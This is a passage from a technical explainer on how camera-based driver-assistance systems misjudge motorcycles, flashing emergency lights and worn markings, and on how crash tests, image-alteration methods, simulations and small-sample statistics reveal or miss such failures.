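where *f* is again the focal length in pixels. The camera measures *w*, but the software has to assume *W*. A car's lamps might be 1.5 metres apart, and a motorcycle with two lamps might have them only 0.3 metres apart.

In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the motorcycle's lamps span 10 pixels at 30 metres, as do the car's at 150 metres. Software that assumes every pair of lamps belongs to a car will therefore place the motorcycle at five times its true distance.

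The lamps' height in the image could distinguish the motorcycle from the distant car. If the camera is 1.4 metres above a flat road and the lamps are 0.7 metres above it, the motorcycle's lamps appear about 23 pixels below the horizon and the car's about 5. But a one-degree error in the camera's pitch (its tilt up or down) shifts both by about 17 pixels, nearly as much as the difference between them.

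| | Motorcycle at 30 m | Car at 150 m |
|---|---|---|
| Real lamp spacing | 0.3 m | 1.5 m |
| Spacing in the image | 10 pixels | 10 pixels |
| Position on a flat road | 23 pixels below the horizon | 5 below |
| Apparent position if the nose dips one degree and the software doesn't correct for it | 6 below | 13 above |
| Spacing one second later, if the gap closes at 5 m/s | 12 pixels | 10.3 pixels |

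*Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation Framework for Vehicle Safety Systems* (2026) describes a program that estimates pitch from lane markings. This correction is sensible, but it works only when the camera can detect the paint.

Lamp height can also distort distance estimates. The formula for the distance to a point on the road gives twice the true distance for a lamp 0.7 metres up, because the lamp is half as high as the camera. It gives no distance for a beacon on the roof of a fire engine, because the beacon is higher than the camera. *Provident Vehicle Detection at Night for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2021) points out that this kind of formula can also fail for reflected light, for instance on a guardrail.

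When the spacing is unknown, software can measure the number plate instead. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (Reddy, 2026) describes a method that identifies the US state that issued the plate, looks up how tall its characters are, and calculates the distance from their height in the image. In outdoor tests the average error was 2.3% at 10 metres. The method's range is limited, because characters 7 centimetres tall would cover 7 pixels at 10 metres in the example camera but only about 2 at 30 metres. American motorcycle plates are also smaller than car plates, so if the software mistook one for a car's plate, it would again overestimate the distance.

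### The lamps move apart as the car approaches

A wrong assumption about lamp spacing does not by itself explain a crash. Suppose a car is closing on the motorcycle at 5 m/s from 30 metres away. After one second the gap is 25 metres and the lamps are 12 pixels apart. Software that assumes a spacing of 1.5 metres will calculate that the distance fell from 150 metres to 125, a closing speed of 25 m/s. The distance and speed are both five times too large, but the calculated time to collision is still correct, at five seconds, because, as with the painted wall, it depends only on how fast the image expands.

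If anything, the car should then brake too hard, because it appears to be approaching a much slower vehicle. The mistake can cause a crash only if something else also goes wrong. The software might estimate distance separately in each frame and smooth away the changes, or discard the lights as a doubtful detection. It might also measure the widening space between the lights too late, since at long range that spacing changes by less than a pixel a second.

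### Motorcycle crashes since 2022

In the summer of 2022, three Teslas on Autopilot hit motorcycles in the dark within 51 days, and all three riders died. McFarland gives the police accounts in *Tesla Autopilot's safety questioned after latest fatal motorcycle crash*. At least two more fatal crashes with driver assistance engaged followed in 2024 and 2025.

| Place and date | Time | What happened |
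|---|---|---|
| Riverside, California, July 7, 2022 | 4:47 a.m. | Model Y hit a motorcycle that was already lying on the road |
| Draper, Utah, July 24, 2022 | 1:09 a.m. | Model 3 hit a motorcycle from behind |
| Palm Beach County, Florida, August 26, 2022 | 2:11 a.m. | Model 3 hit a motorcycle from behind; its driver was impaired |
| Snohomish County, Washington, April 19, 2024 | Shortly before 4 p.m. | Model S hit a motorcycle that had stopped in traffic |
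| Moraine, Ohio, July 23, 2025 | About 8:15 p.m. | Model X and a three-wheeled motorcycle collided at an intersection |

The tail-light explanation came from a video by the motorcycle channel FortNine. RideApart's *Here's Why Tesla's Autopilot Might Have A Problem Seeing Motorcycles* summarises it and calls it "just a theory", though a solid one. The motorcycles in the first two crashes, a Yamaha V-Star and a Harley-Davidson Sportster, had low tail lights set close together. In the dark, Autopilot might have mistaken them for the lights of a car much farther away. The video's presenter blames Tesla's removal of radar and suggests riders move from side to side in their lane when a car approaches from behind.

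The advice makes geometric sense. Moving half a metre sideways at 30 metres shifts the lamps by about 17 pixels, while a car 150 metres away would have to move 2.5 metres to produce the same shift. But nobody appears to have tested whether moving sideways changes how a Tesla responds.

The Riverside crash is poor evidence for the tail-light explanation. Early reports, such as AP's *US agency probes Tesla crashes that killed 2 motorcyclists* (2022), said the rider came off the motorcycle in the collision. The California Highway Patrol later said that the rider had already hit a dividing wall and fallen, and that the Tesla struck only the motorcycle. A motorcycle on its side doesn't show a level pair of tail lights to the traffic behind it, and this one was an unfamiliar obstacle for the Tesla's software on a dark road.

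The Utah crash fits better, because the Tesla's driver told police that Autopilot was on and that he had not seen the motorcycle. But the car probably had a radar, although the reports don't establish whether its software was still using it. RevZilla's *Federal officials investigating two recent crashes involving Teslas that killed motorcyclists* (2022) identifies the car as a 2020 Model 3, and Nedelea's *Tesla Investigated For Two Motorcyclists Killed In Autopilot Crashes* (2022) reports that Tesla removed radar only from Model 3s built after May 2021. The rider's parents have sued Tesla and the driver, alleging that the car was travelling at 75–80 mph (121–129 km/h) and that the driver was "tired" (Jin, 2024).

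The Florida crash also fits, since it was a rear impact at night. As with the Utah crash, no public record shows what the car's software detected.

Gaitán's *Family of WA man killed by Tesla driver using Autopilot sues company* describes the data police obtained from the car in the Washington crash. The driver had turned on FSD, was looking at his phone, and had his hands off the wheel for more than a minute. The car detected a possible collision and began emergency braking, but he overrode it by pressing the accelerator. The crash also happened in daylight, so misread tail lights are a very unlikely cause.

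Little is known about the Ohio crash. Electrek's *A Tesla killed a motorcyclist on Autopilot/FSD, Tesla's own data confirms* (2026) matched the police account to a report that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. The report confirms that driver assistance was engaged and gives a speed of 49 mph (79 km/h), but Tesla withheld the description of the crash and the software version. The crash happened at an intersection before sunset, so it may have had nothing to do with rear lights.

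The website FuelArc found five motorcyclist deaths since 2022 in federal data on driver assistance and automated driving, Futurism reports. All five involved Teslas, and in four the Tesla had front-end damage. The count doesn't show that Teslas are more dangerous to motorcyclists than other cars, because it doesn't account for how far each make's cars drove with their systems on. Tesla also collects crash data from its cars automatically, so it may report crashes that other manufacturers never hear about.

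### What the federal investigation found

NHTSA sent teams to the first two crashes and said it might add them to its investigation of Autopilot. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which closed that investigation, covers 956 reported crashes. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could determine how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. In 59 of them, it was visible for at least five seconds. In a larger set of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged.

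This explains why the drivers didn't prevent the crashes, but not why the cars failed to brake. The document does not cover lamp spacing or include separate results for motorcycles. The tail-light explanation is geometrically possible and consistent with two of the five crashes, but no published investigation appears to have confirmed it or ruled it out. A night-time track test could do so, using a soft motorcycle target with adjustable lamp spacing.

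### Braking for motorcycles and trucks

The evidence that cars brake less reliably for motorcycles in general is much better. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, compared cars with and without forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, using more than 160,000 police-reported crashes from 18 states between 2017 and 2021. IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) reports that the systems cut rear-end crashes with other cars by 53%, with motorcycles by 41%, and with medium or heavy trucks by 38%.

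The systems would prevent 53% of rear-end crashes with cars, but only 41% of those with motorcycles and 38% of those with trucks. The institute estimates that if they worked as well for motorcycles and trucks as for cars, they would prevent another 500 motorcycle crashes and 5,500 truck crashes a year. The benefit in lives could be large relative to the number of crashes prevented, because motorcycles and trucks are the struck vehicles in only about 3% of rear-end crashes, but in 43% of the fatal ones in which a passenger vehicle hits another vehicle from behind.

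IIHS and Transport Canada drove five 2021–22 models toward various vehicles and dummy targets at 31 to 44 mph (50 to 71 km/h). The cars gave a collision warning in about 9 of 10 trials with the standard dummy car, but only about 7 of 10 with two motorcycle targets. They gave a warning in fewer than 8 of 10 trials with a school bus, a fire truck and two kinds of trailer.

The researchers attribute these differences to size and shape. A motorcycle is narrow, which makes it hard for cameras and radar to identify, while the dimensions of very large vehicles seem to cause errors in the software. Neither study isolates the effect of lighting, and a narrow vehicle would be harder to detect even at noon, so the 41% figure doesn't support the tail-light explanation.

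McFarland cites a separate IIHS result on how lighting affects pedestrian detection. In daylight, 19 of 23 vehicles earned one of the top two ratings. At night, only four earned the top rating, and more than half received a basic score or no credit. Darkness clearly makes detection harder, but pedestrians carry no lamps, so these results don't show how software interprets a pair of tail lights either.

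IIHS has since made its test harder. The original test used only a dummy car, at speeds up to 25 mph (40 km/h). IIHS dropped it once every vehicle was earning the top rating. The new test runs at 31, 37 and 43 mph (50, 60 and 70 km/h) and adds a motorcycle target and a real semitrailer. To score points, a car must give a warning at least 2.1 seconds before impact. At 43 mph, it is then about 40 metres from the target, and lamps 0.3 metres apart would span about 7 pixels at that distance.

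IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reports that 22 of 30 vehicles earned a good or acceptable rating. Only 3 of the first 10 vehicles did so the previous year, but those 10 were all small SUVs, so the two results are only loosely comparable.

Vehicles most often missed a better rating because of the motorcycle target. Those rated good stopped in time in most of the motorcycle trials. Those rated acceptable all hit the target in the 43 mph test, some while still travelling at more than 25 mph. Every vehicle rated poor hit it even in the slowest test, when it was in the centre of the lane. Several manufacturers have already built systems that brake for a motorcycle-shaped target.

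### How flashing lights disturb a detector

Emergency vehicles' lights can overwhelm a camera, the opposite of the problem with a dim motorcycle. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied this at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev with partners at Fujitsu and the University of California, Irvine. They fitted flashing lights to ordinary cars and filmed them with seven driver-assistance cameras, including the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, then ran four widely used object detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) on the video.

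With the lights off, the detectors recognised the car in the Tesla footage with a steady confidence above 0.9. With the lights on, their confidence fluctuated, and for three of the four detectors it sometimes dropped below 0.4. In one pair of frames, SSD's confidence was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

The researchers traced the cause to the beacons' flashing. A light sensor pointed at one set of beacons recorded a peak at 1.3 cycles per second, and all four detectors' confidence scores had a peak at the same frequency. Flare from the lamps spreads across the image and changes the car's apparent colours, so the detector's input changes with every flash.

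At that rate, one cycle lasts about 0.77 seconds. If the confidence were too low for half of each cycle, a car at 108 km/h would travel about 11 metres during each gap. The researchers tried three trackers, which should bridge such gaps, but they did not make up for the lost detections.

The effect depended on the equipment and the surroundings. With one set of blue lights, Faster R-CNN still detected the car in 90% of frames at a confidence threshold of 0.9. With a blue and red set, the detector's confidence fell below 0.4 in about 20% of frames. When the team filmed a car from five metres away as night fell, the lowest confidence with the lights on was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in darkness. Longer exposures also made the confidence fluctuate more.

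Distance also affected detection, and Faster R-CNN did best at 10 metres. At 3 metres the lights saturated the image, and at 30 metres flare could hide the car completely. The team did not test beyond 30 metres, but a car travelling at 108 km/h needs about 92 metres to stop on dry asphalt, according to the NIST stopping formula. The results are therefore most relevant to the last moments before a crash, and the effect at the distances where braking should begin is unknown.

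The study is good evidence that flashing lights can disturb common detectors, but it didn't test the software in any production car. It began as an attempt to explain a series of Tesla crashes into emergency vehicles. When Hope (2024) covered an earlier version in *Self-Driving Cars Confused by Flashing Emergency Lights, Study Finds*, the researchers said "We do not know" when asked if they had found the cause. NHTSA told the researchers it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights.

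### A software remedy for flare

Feldman and colleagues first tried four existing methods of removing flare from images. These left the detectors with an average confidence below 0.6, and three of the four took about 40 milliseconds or more per frame, too slow for a camera that records 30 frames a second.

Their own remedy, Caracetamol, has two branches. In one, a small network removes the flare from each frame and passes the result to a copy of the detector that was retrained on night scenes with artificial emergency lights. In the other, the original detector processes the untouched frame. A final step combines both sets of detections, so the system keeps everything the original detector would have found.

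The table shows results for the flare-removal network and retrained detector on real YouTube videos of emergency vehicles. The first figure in each cell is for the original detector.

| Detector | Average confidence | Lowest confidence | Detections above 0.5 | Detections above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 0.18 → 0.59 | 51% → 100% | 24% → 7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.21 → 0.45 | 71% → 95% | 28% → 61% |
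| SSD | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 47% → 56% | 23% → 21% |

The improvement for YOLOv3 depends on the threshold. At 0.5 the retrained detector always detected the car, but at 0.8 it would detect the car less often than before. For Faster R-CNN, retraining alone raised the average to 0.80 and removing the flare added almost nothing, while YOLOv3 needed both steps. Together, the steps took 26 milliseconds per frame with YOLOv3 and 37 with Faster R-CNN on one graphics card, and somewhat less on a faster one.

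Higher confidence scores are useful only if the detector doesn't also give higher scores to things that aren't there. Feldman and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. They placed artificial lights at random in the training images, often away from any vehicle. Combining two detectors' results can also combine their false alarms. They also used about 1,000 images from the YouTube collection to help train the flare-removal network, so a test on entirely new footage would be more convincing.

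### Culver City: a visible truck and no braking

A crash into a fire truck can have causes other than flare. On January 22, 2018, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was following another vehicle in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. A fire truck was stopped diagonally across the lane ahead with its emergency lights on. The lead vehicle moved right to go around it, but the Tesla stayed in the lane, accelerated, and hit the truck at about 31 mph (50 km/h), according to NTSB's *Car with automated vehicle controls crashes into fire truck*. No one was in the truck, and the Tesla's driver reported no injuries.

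The crash may have been a failure of perception, with the software detecting the truck too late. Or the sensors may have registered the truck early enough but the software failed to brake, for example because it filtered out stationary radar returns. The car's acceleration is consistent with both explanations. As in Mountain View, the cruise control had been limiting the car's speed behind slower traffic and sped up once the lane seemed clear.

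Flare is an unlikely cause because the crash happened at about 8:40 in the morning, and flashing lights had little effect on detectors in bright daylight. The truck's shape is a more likely cause, since the truck was at an angle to the lane and IIHS found that newer cars warned less reliably of a fire truck than of a dummy car. The Tesla may also have filtered out the truck as a stationary object, because it was already parked when the car's sensors could first detect it.

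The NTSB reported in 2019 that, according to the car's recorded data, its system detected a stationary object ahead and gave a collision warning about half a second before impact, when the car was about 7 metres from the truck and too close to stop. The software could have detected the truck late or discarded earlier signs of it, and these data don't establish which. The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, to Autopilot's design, which let him disengage from driving, and to his using the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

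In a similar crash at about 4 a.m. on February 18, 2023, a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck parked diagonally across Interstate 680 in California, and the Tesla's driver died. Carscoops reports that emergency vehicles at the scene had their warning lights flashing. Flare from the lights could have contributed in the dark, but the truck was also stationary and at an angle, so this crash alone doesn't establish which factor was responsible.

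A track test could separate the causes. Engineers would drive the car toward the same truck, parked and then moving slowly, with its beacons on and off in each case. If the car failed only with the beacons on, flare would be the likely cause. If it failed whenever the truck was parked, with or without beacons, the likely cause would be how the software handles stationary objects. Retraining the camera's detector on flashing lights would fix the first problem but might not help with the second.

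### Brake lights, strip lamps and broken bulbs

Software can also use rear lights to predict what a driver is about to do, but it must first recognise whether the brake lights and turn signals are on. Researchers have had few labelled examples to train it with. *TLD* (Chai, Mu and Xu, 2024) provides 152,690 labelled frames from 17.78 hours of driving around the world, with 307,509 labelled vehicles. It also includes about 1.5 million unlabelled frames for studying how the lights change over time.

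TLD labels brake lights and turn signals separately. Many earlier datasets gave each vehicle a single label, such as "brake on" or "turning left", so when a car braked before a turn, one of the two signals went unrecorded.

In daylight, sun on a red lens can make an unlit lamp look lit. At night, the lit tail lights sit close to the brake lights, which makes braking harder to recognise. Chai and colleagues recommend relying on the high central brake light instead, since it stays dark until the driver brakes. Turn signals blink, so you can't tell from one frame whether a signal is off or between flashes. Some newer cars have strips that light up in sequence, and these may appear only partly lit in a single frame.

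Chai and colleagues' program first detects and tracks each vehicle, then classifies its lamps. This avoids guessing which lamps belong together, but if the vehicle detector misses a dark motorcycle, the program never examines its tail light. Older programs that start from the lamps often check that they form a symmetrical pair. That check rejects many stray lights, but also any motorcycle with a single tail light.

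A dead bulb creates the same problem on a car. If the left tail light fails, a program that needs a pair may find no vehicle, or may pair the right lamp with one on another vehicle. When the driver brakes, it could also pair the right lamp with the central brake light. Those two lamps are about 0.75 metres apart horizontally, half the usual spacing, so the program would judge the car to be twice as far away as it is. They are also at different heights, which should reveal the mistake if the program checks for it.

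There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. No public dataset appears to label failed lamps, and TLD labels what a driver is signalling but not whether every bulb works. Trailers with improvised lamps and vehicles with aftermarket lights are also hard to find in published tests. Researchers could easily create some of these cases by editing one lamp out of existing night-time images. They could then measure how often the detector misses the vehicle or misjudges its distance.

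## How rare perception failures are tested

Official tests include neither cars with dead tail lights nor worn lane lines, though engineers could easily set up both on a test track. Engineers can study such scenes by running a car on a track, analysing recordings from public roads, altering images or simulating the whole drive.

### Track tests with dummy targets

In a track test, a real car approaches a soft target at a set speed. Instruments record when the car warns or brakes, and its speed if it hits the target. The test covers the sensors, software and brakes together, but each run takes time, so a laboratory can try only a few situations.

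Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), the manufacturer predicts the result for every combination of speed and impact position. For most scenarios, the laboratory then checks three to five randomly chosen combinations from the standard range and two from an extended range. If a car falls short of the predictions in 10% of the standard combinations, there is about a 73% chance that three random checks will find none of these failures.

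When a car misses its predicted result, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car passes the check if both succeed. A car that fails one run in five would therefore pass a given check about 93% of the time.

Euro NCAP requires a dry track without strong shadows, and the car may not drive directly towards or away from the sun. It also bans overhead signs, manhole covers near the car's path, and "vehicle-like silhouettes" in the background. These rules make results comparable between laboratories, but they exclude edge cases such as a billboard with a picture of a van.

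The lane-keeping tests use intact lines too. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026) specifies standard solid or dashed lines 10 to 25 centimetres wide, and a road edge of grass or gravel. The car drifts sideways at 0.2 to 0.7 metres per second, and the laboratory checks whether it steers back in time. Lane centring, the kind of function that steered the Tesla in Mountain View, stays off during these tests. Manufacturers can earn points for handling lines of different colours, widths and types, but Euro NCAP does not list worn lines among these variations.

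US and UN rules have the same gaps. The US braking standard, FMVSS 127, requires automatic emergency braking on all new light vehicles, from September 2029 for most manufacturers. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (NHTSA, 2024) amended the standard. According to VBOX Automotive (2026), it was still in litigation early this year, but the deadline had not moved. No US standard requires lane keeping assist, although NHTSA has added it to its consumer ratings programme. UN Regulation 152 covers emergency braking in cars, and Regulation 79 covers steering.

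| | Euro NCAP ratings | US standard | UN regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking targets | Car, motorcyclist, cyclist, pedestrian | Car, pedestrian | Car, cyclist, pedestrian |
| Lines in lane-keeping tests | Standard solid and dashed lines | No required test | Lines in good condition |
| Check for false braking | Manufacturer's evidence, with track tests possible | Two track tests | A set of listed scenarios |
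| Worn lines, road pictures or unusual lamps | No | No | No |

Euro NCAP comes closest to testing unusual vehicles. Manufacturers can earn points for showing that a car detects vehicles of different shapes and colours, or works in glare and darkness, but they earn these points mostly with their own road data. If Euro NCAP asks for a track check in darkness, the target must have realistic lighting, so a motorcycle with unusual lamps is not part of the test. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes other variations that laboratories can set up, such as a parked SUV, a rubbish bin or an oncoming car's headlamps near a pedestrian, but none involves a misleading picture.

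### Tests for false braking

A car that brakes for everything would do well in a test that contains only real obstacles, so the US standard includes two situations in which the car should keep going. 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* describes both. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that road crews use to cover holes. In the other, it passes between two vehicles that are outside its path. The car fails if automatic braking slows it at more than 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared).

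The steel plate is a good test of radar, but it provides little evidence about a camera that mistakes a picture for a vehicle.

UN Regulation 152 lists other situations, including a vehicle ahead that turns off the road and a bend with a stationary object behind the guardrail. Euro NCAP instead requires a dossier if a car slows by more than 35 km/h in a test at 40 km/h or above. In it, the manufacturer must show that false braking is rare in real traffic. Euro NCAP may check this on a track, but sets no maximum rate of false braking.

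Two tests using pictures would be simple to add. In one, a laboratory could put a photograph of a van beside or above the lane, and the car should continue. In the other, it could block the lane with a wall showing a picture of a road, and the car should stop. A car that always braked or ignored stationary objects would fail one of the tests.

### Recordings from public roads

Driving logs record camera images, other sensor data and the car's decisions over thousands or millions of kilometres. Engineers count how often the car brakes without cause, or compare its detections with labels that people add later. They can also count how often an unusual scene occurs, which a track test cannot show.

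False braking is relatively easy to find in a log because the car's deceleration shows it, but missed obstacles are harder to find. If the car fails to detect a motorcycle in the next lane and nothing happens, the log may contain no sign of the error. Engineers need human labels, a second sensor or a driver's intervention to find it. Another camera system is an imperfect check, as the lane-keeping logs showed.

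Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) has spaces for the distance driven, the share driven at night or on wet roads, the detection rate and the rate of false braking. Manufacturers can leave out figures they consider commercially sensitive, and Euro NCAP does not compare the results with fixed thresholds. Euro NCAP also asks for at least three video clips of 3 to 5 seconds for each condition and type of road user that the manufacturer claims. Three successful clips show that the car can detect something, but not how often it fails to do so.

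Engineers can also run new software on old recordings. This tests perception on real scenes at low cost, but the new software cannot change what happens next in the recording. If it would have braked two seconds earlier, the recording still shows the view from a car that did not brake then.

### Changing an image when the answer is known

Researchers have few photographs of rare scenes, so they alter ordinary ones. Metamorphic testing avoids much of the slow work of labelling each new image by hand. The tester changes an image in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer, then checks whether the software's output changes accordingly.

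For example, light rain should not change the position or colour that the software reports for a traffic light. If the tester turns a red light green, the software should report a green light in the same place.

In *TigAug*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply this method to traffic-light detectors. Their program, also called TigAug, alters images in twelve ways. Four imitate rain, snow, fog and lens flare, and three imitate overexposure, underexposure and motion blur. The other five recolour, move, add, rotate or shrink the traffic lights.

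The researchers write the expected results as two rules:

*m*(*τ*(*i*)) = *m*(*i*) for weather and camera changes

*m*(*τ*(*i*)) = *τ*(*m*(*i*)) for changes to the lights

Here *i* is the original image, *τ* is the change and *m* is the detector's output. Suppose the detector finds a red light between pixels 600 and 620 from the left edge, and TigAug moves the light 20 pixels to the right. The detector should now report a red light between pixels 620 and 640. If it reports green, gives the old position or finds nothing, the test catches the error without anyone having to label the new image.

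Recolouring a traffic light takes more work. TigAug cuts out the light, fills the hole with matching background and swaps red for green. It then turns the housing upside down to keep the red lamp at the top, and blends the light back into the picture. It changes all the red and green lights in an image together so that signals for the same direction do not contradict each other.

### What TigAug found

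Lu and colleagues tested four detectors (YOLOv5, YOLOX, Faster R-CNN and SSD) on two public datasets, LISA and Bosch. They measured mean average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector and depends partly on how closely the detector outlines each light.

On the altered images, the score fell by an average of 39.8%. YOLOv5's score on LISA, for example, fell from 0.615 to 0.422. Rotating the lights lowered the score the most, by 63.9%, followed by motion blur at 63.5%. Fog lowered it by 50.3%, and shrinking the lights lowered it by 17.1%.

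After some of the weather and camera changes, detectors also mistook a car's tail light for a traffic light. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

Retraining the detectors with altered versions of 20% of the training images raised their scores on the altered test images by an average of 67.5% and hardly changed their scores on the original images. After training on all twelve changes together, YOLOv5 scored 0.608 on the altered LISA images, nearly matching its original score on unaltered ones.

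The improvement may be smaller on real roads. TigAug made both the training and test images, so a detector could learn to handle its artificial fog but still fail in real fog. Graduate students judged about 28% of the altered images unnatural. Removing those images from the training data barely changed the scores, but the remaining altered images were still artificial.

A detector that misses a light in both the original and the altered image still satisfies the first rule, because its output stays the same. Human labels on the original image reveal this error. The rule is wrong if the fog is thick enough to hide the light completely, because the detector should no longer find it.

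The method would suit other edge cases. A tester could fade a lane line in small steps and check that the reported lane stays in the same place while the line is still visible. Moving a motorcycle's two tail lamps closer together should not change its estimated distance. Putting a picture of a road on a truck should not stop the system from detecting the truck. This last test would need video, because the picture's motion may be what distinguishes it from a real road.

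### Why good image scores need not mean safe driving

An image test evaluates each picture separately, but in a moving car, steering changes the next image the camera records. A lane detector's error might point a car 0.3 degrees too far right. In a recording, the next frame still shows the view from the original driver's path, so the error looks equally small in every frame. In a car travelling at 108 km/h, the same error causes a drift of 16 centimetres a second. After four seconds without correction, the car is 63 centimetres off course, and its camera may record a view that was not in the training images.

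Errors can also become harmless during driving. For example, if the detector's errors alternate between left and right, the steering may average them out. An image score cannot distinguish harmless errors from harmful ones, and it usually counts a missed car in a distant car park the same as one directly ahead.

A closed-loop simulation runs the driving software on a virtual road with traffic, and the software's steering and braking change each new camera image. Researchers measure collisions, stops and progress along the route. The simulation also tests planning, which matters because the software may detect an obstacle and still drive into it, as happened in Fail2Drive.

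But the simulated images may lack the glare, sensor noise or worn textures that cause a failure on a real road. Simulators that build scenes from real recordings look more realistic. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, consider them a natural next step but still too resource-intensive for many repeated runs. Confirming the exact position and size of objects in these simulators is also an unsolved problem.

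Ordinary simulators also have faults. Bulat and colleagues considered placing 23 objects beside a virtual road. Seven of them passed the initial checks but then tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the surface.

### How far a scene can change before a car fails

A single test scene shows whether the car passes or fails, but not how close it came to the other outcome. Bulat and colleagues propose changing one measured feature of a scene in steps and finding where the car's behaviour changes. They call the result a failure-boundary profile.

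In the main example, two parked cars narrow the road in twelve steps, from a gap of 3.64 metres to none. The simulated car is 1.84 metres wide and needs 2.30 metres, including room for mirrors and a safety margin. It should therefore drive through the eight widest gaps and stop at the four narrowest.

For each gap, the researchers estimate the probability that the car tries to pass, which they call commitment, and the probability that it passes without contact, which they call competence. Where the results are mixed, they fit this curve:

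*P*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*β*(*x* − *x*\*)))

Here *x* is the width of the gap, *β* is the steepness of the curve and *x*\* is the boundary, the width at which the probability is one half. For the driving model TFv6, the boundary is 2.82 metres for trying to pass and 2.84 metres for passing cleanly. TFv6 therefore tends to stop at about the width where it would begin to hit the cars. It is also too cautious, since it stopped in 8 of its 24 runs at gaps that were wide enough.

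SimLingo tried to pass at every width, even when the parked cars closed the road completely, but it needed a gap of 3.38 metres to pass cleanly. The usual driving score hid this problem because it multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other violations, so a car can score higher by pushing through a blockage than by stopping.

Bulat and colleagues propose a different measure, decision accuracy, which averages how often the car passes cleanly where it should go and how often it stops where it should stop. A car that always stops scores 0.5. The table gives the driving score at the four blocked gaps, and decision accuracy averaged over this test and two tests of turning across oncoming traffic.

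| Driving software | Stops at blocked gaps | Driving score at blocked gaps | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based driver | 12 of 12 | 37.8 | 0.74 |
| TFv6 | 12 of 12 | 39.1 | 0.60 |
| TransFuser++ | 12 of 12 | 40.6 | 0.49 |
| HiP-AD | 11 of 12 | 39.2 | 0.44 |
| SimLingo | 0 of 12 | 52.2 | 0.28 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 of 12 | 36.1 | 0.26 |

Stopping at a blocked gap did not mean a model would also wait when the gaps in oncoming traffic were too short. TFv6 waited in only 6 of the 29 runs with such short gaps, and TransFuser++ waited in none.

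Another test kept the geometry fixed and changed only the object at the roadside. Each of 14 objects stuck out half a metre into the lane, leaving about 8 metres free. TFv6 passed twelve of them cleanly every time, but stopped in two of three runs each for a vending machine and a plastic chair. Its response depended on what the object was as well as how much room it left, though each object was tested only three times.

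The same method could measure perception more directly. Engineers could lower a lane line's contrast ratio in steps from 6 to 1, or reduce the spacing of a motorcycle's lamps, and find where the car starts to fail. The result would still apply only to the combination of road, light and speed tested. Bulat and colleagues found that no driving model was best in every test.

### What ten clean runs prove

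Repeating an identical simulation can produce different results. Bulat and colleagues ran one scene five times with the same traffic settings and got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision. A single run is therefore only one example of what the software might do.

If a car passes a test ten times without failing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still about 26%, or roughly one run in four. This is because, if the runs are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of ten passes is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%.

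For larger numbers of clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. The limit is about 3% after 100 clean runs and about 1% after 300. Similarly, a log of 100,000 kilometres without false braking is compatible with a rate as high as one false braking every 33,000 kilometres.

A single failure, such as Autopilot's failure with a painted wall in Rober's test, proves that the failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. One failure in ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%.

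Small tests are also poor at ranking cars. If two equally good cars make ten runs each and fail twice in total, there is a 47% chance that one car passes all ten runs and the other passes eight.

These figures are valid only if the runs are independent and represent the conditions of interest. Ten runs at the same wall in one afternoon share the same light, picture and camera, so they may provide little more information than two or three. Repeating identical runs shows how consistently the car behaves in one situation, but varying the light, speed and location gives better evidence about real roads.

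### Multiplying the failure rate by how often the scene occurs

A car's failure rate in a test is not its failure rate on the road, which also depends on how often it meets the scene:

failures per kilometre = scenes per kilometre × failure rate in the scene

The example below uses invented numbers for a worn line beside an exit and a picture of a road blocking the lane.

| | Worn line at an exit | Picture of a road across the lane |
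|---|---|---|
| Scene occurs once every | 1,000 km | 100 million km |
| Failure rate in the scene | 2% | 90% |
| One failure every | 50,000 km | 111 million km |
| Failures in 1 billion km | 20,000 | 9 |

The car handles the worn line far better, but worn lines are so much more common that they cause more than 2,000 times as many failures. With driver assistance, some of these failures are harmless because the driver corrects them, but a robotaxi has no driver to do this. If drivers corrected 99% of the errors at worn lines, 200 would remain.

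Uncertainty in either estimate carries into their product. If the only evidence about the worn line were ten test runs without a failure, the failure rate could be as high as 26%, which would mean one failure every 3,900 kilometres. More track runs would narrow the range for the failure rate, but the estimate of how often cars meet such lines has to come from road surveys or logged driving.

### How a new edge case enters the safety process

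ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken camera, a short circuit or a software bug. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It addresses hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is insufficient, such as when a working camera misreads a billboard. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as looking at a phone while driver assistance steers.

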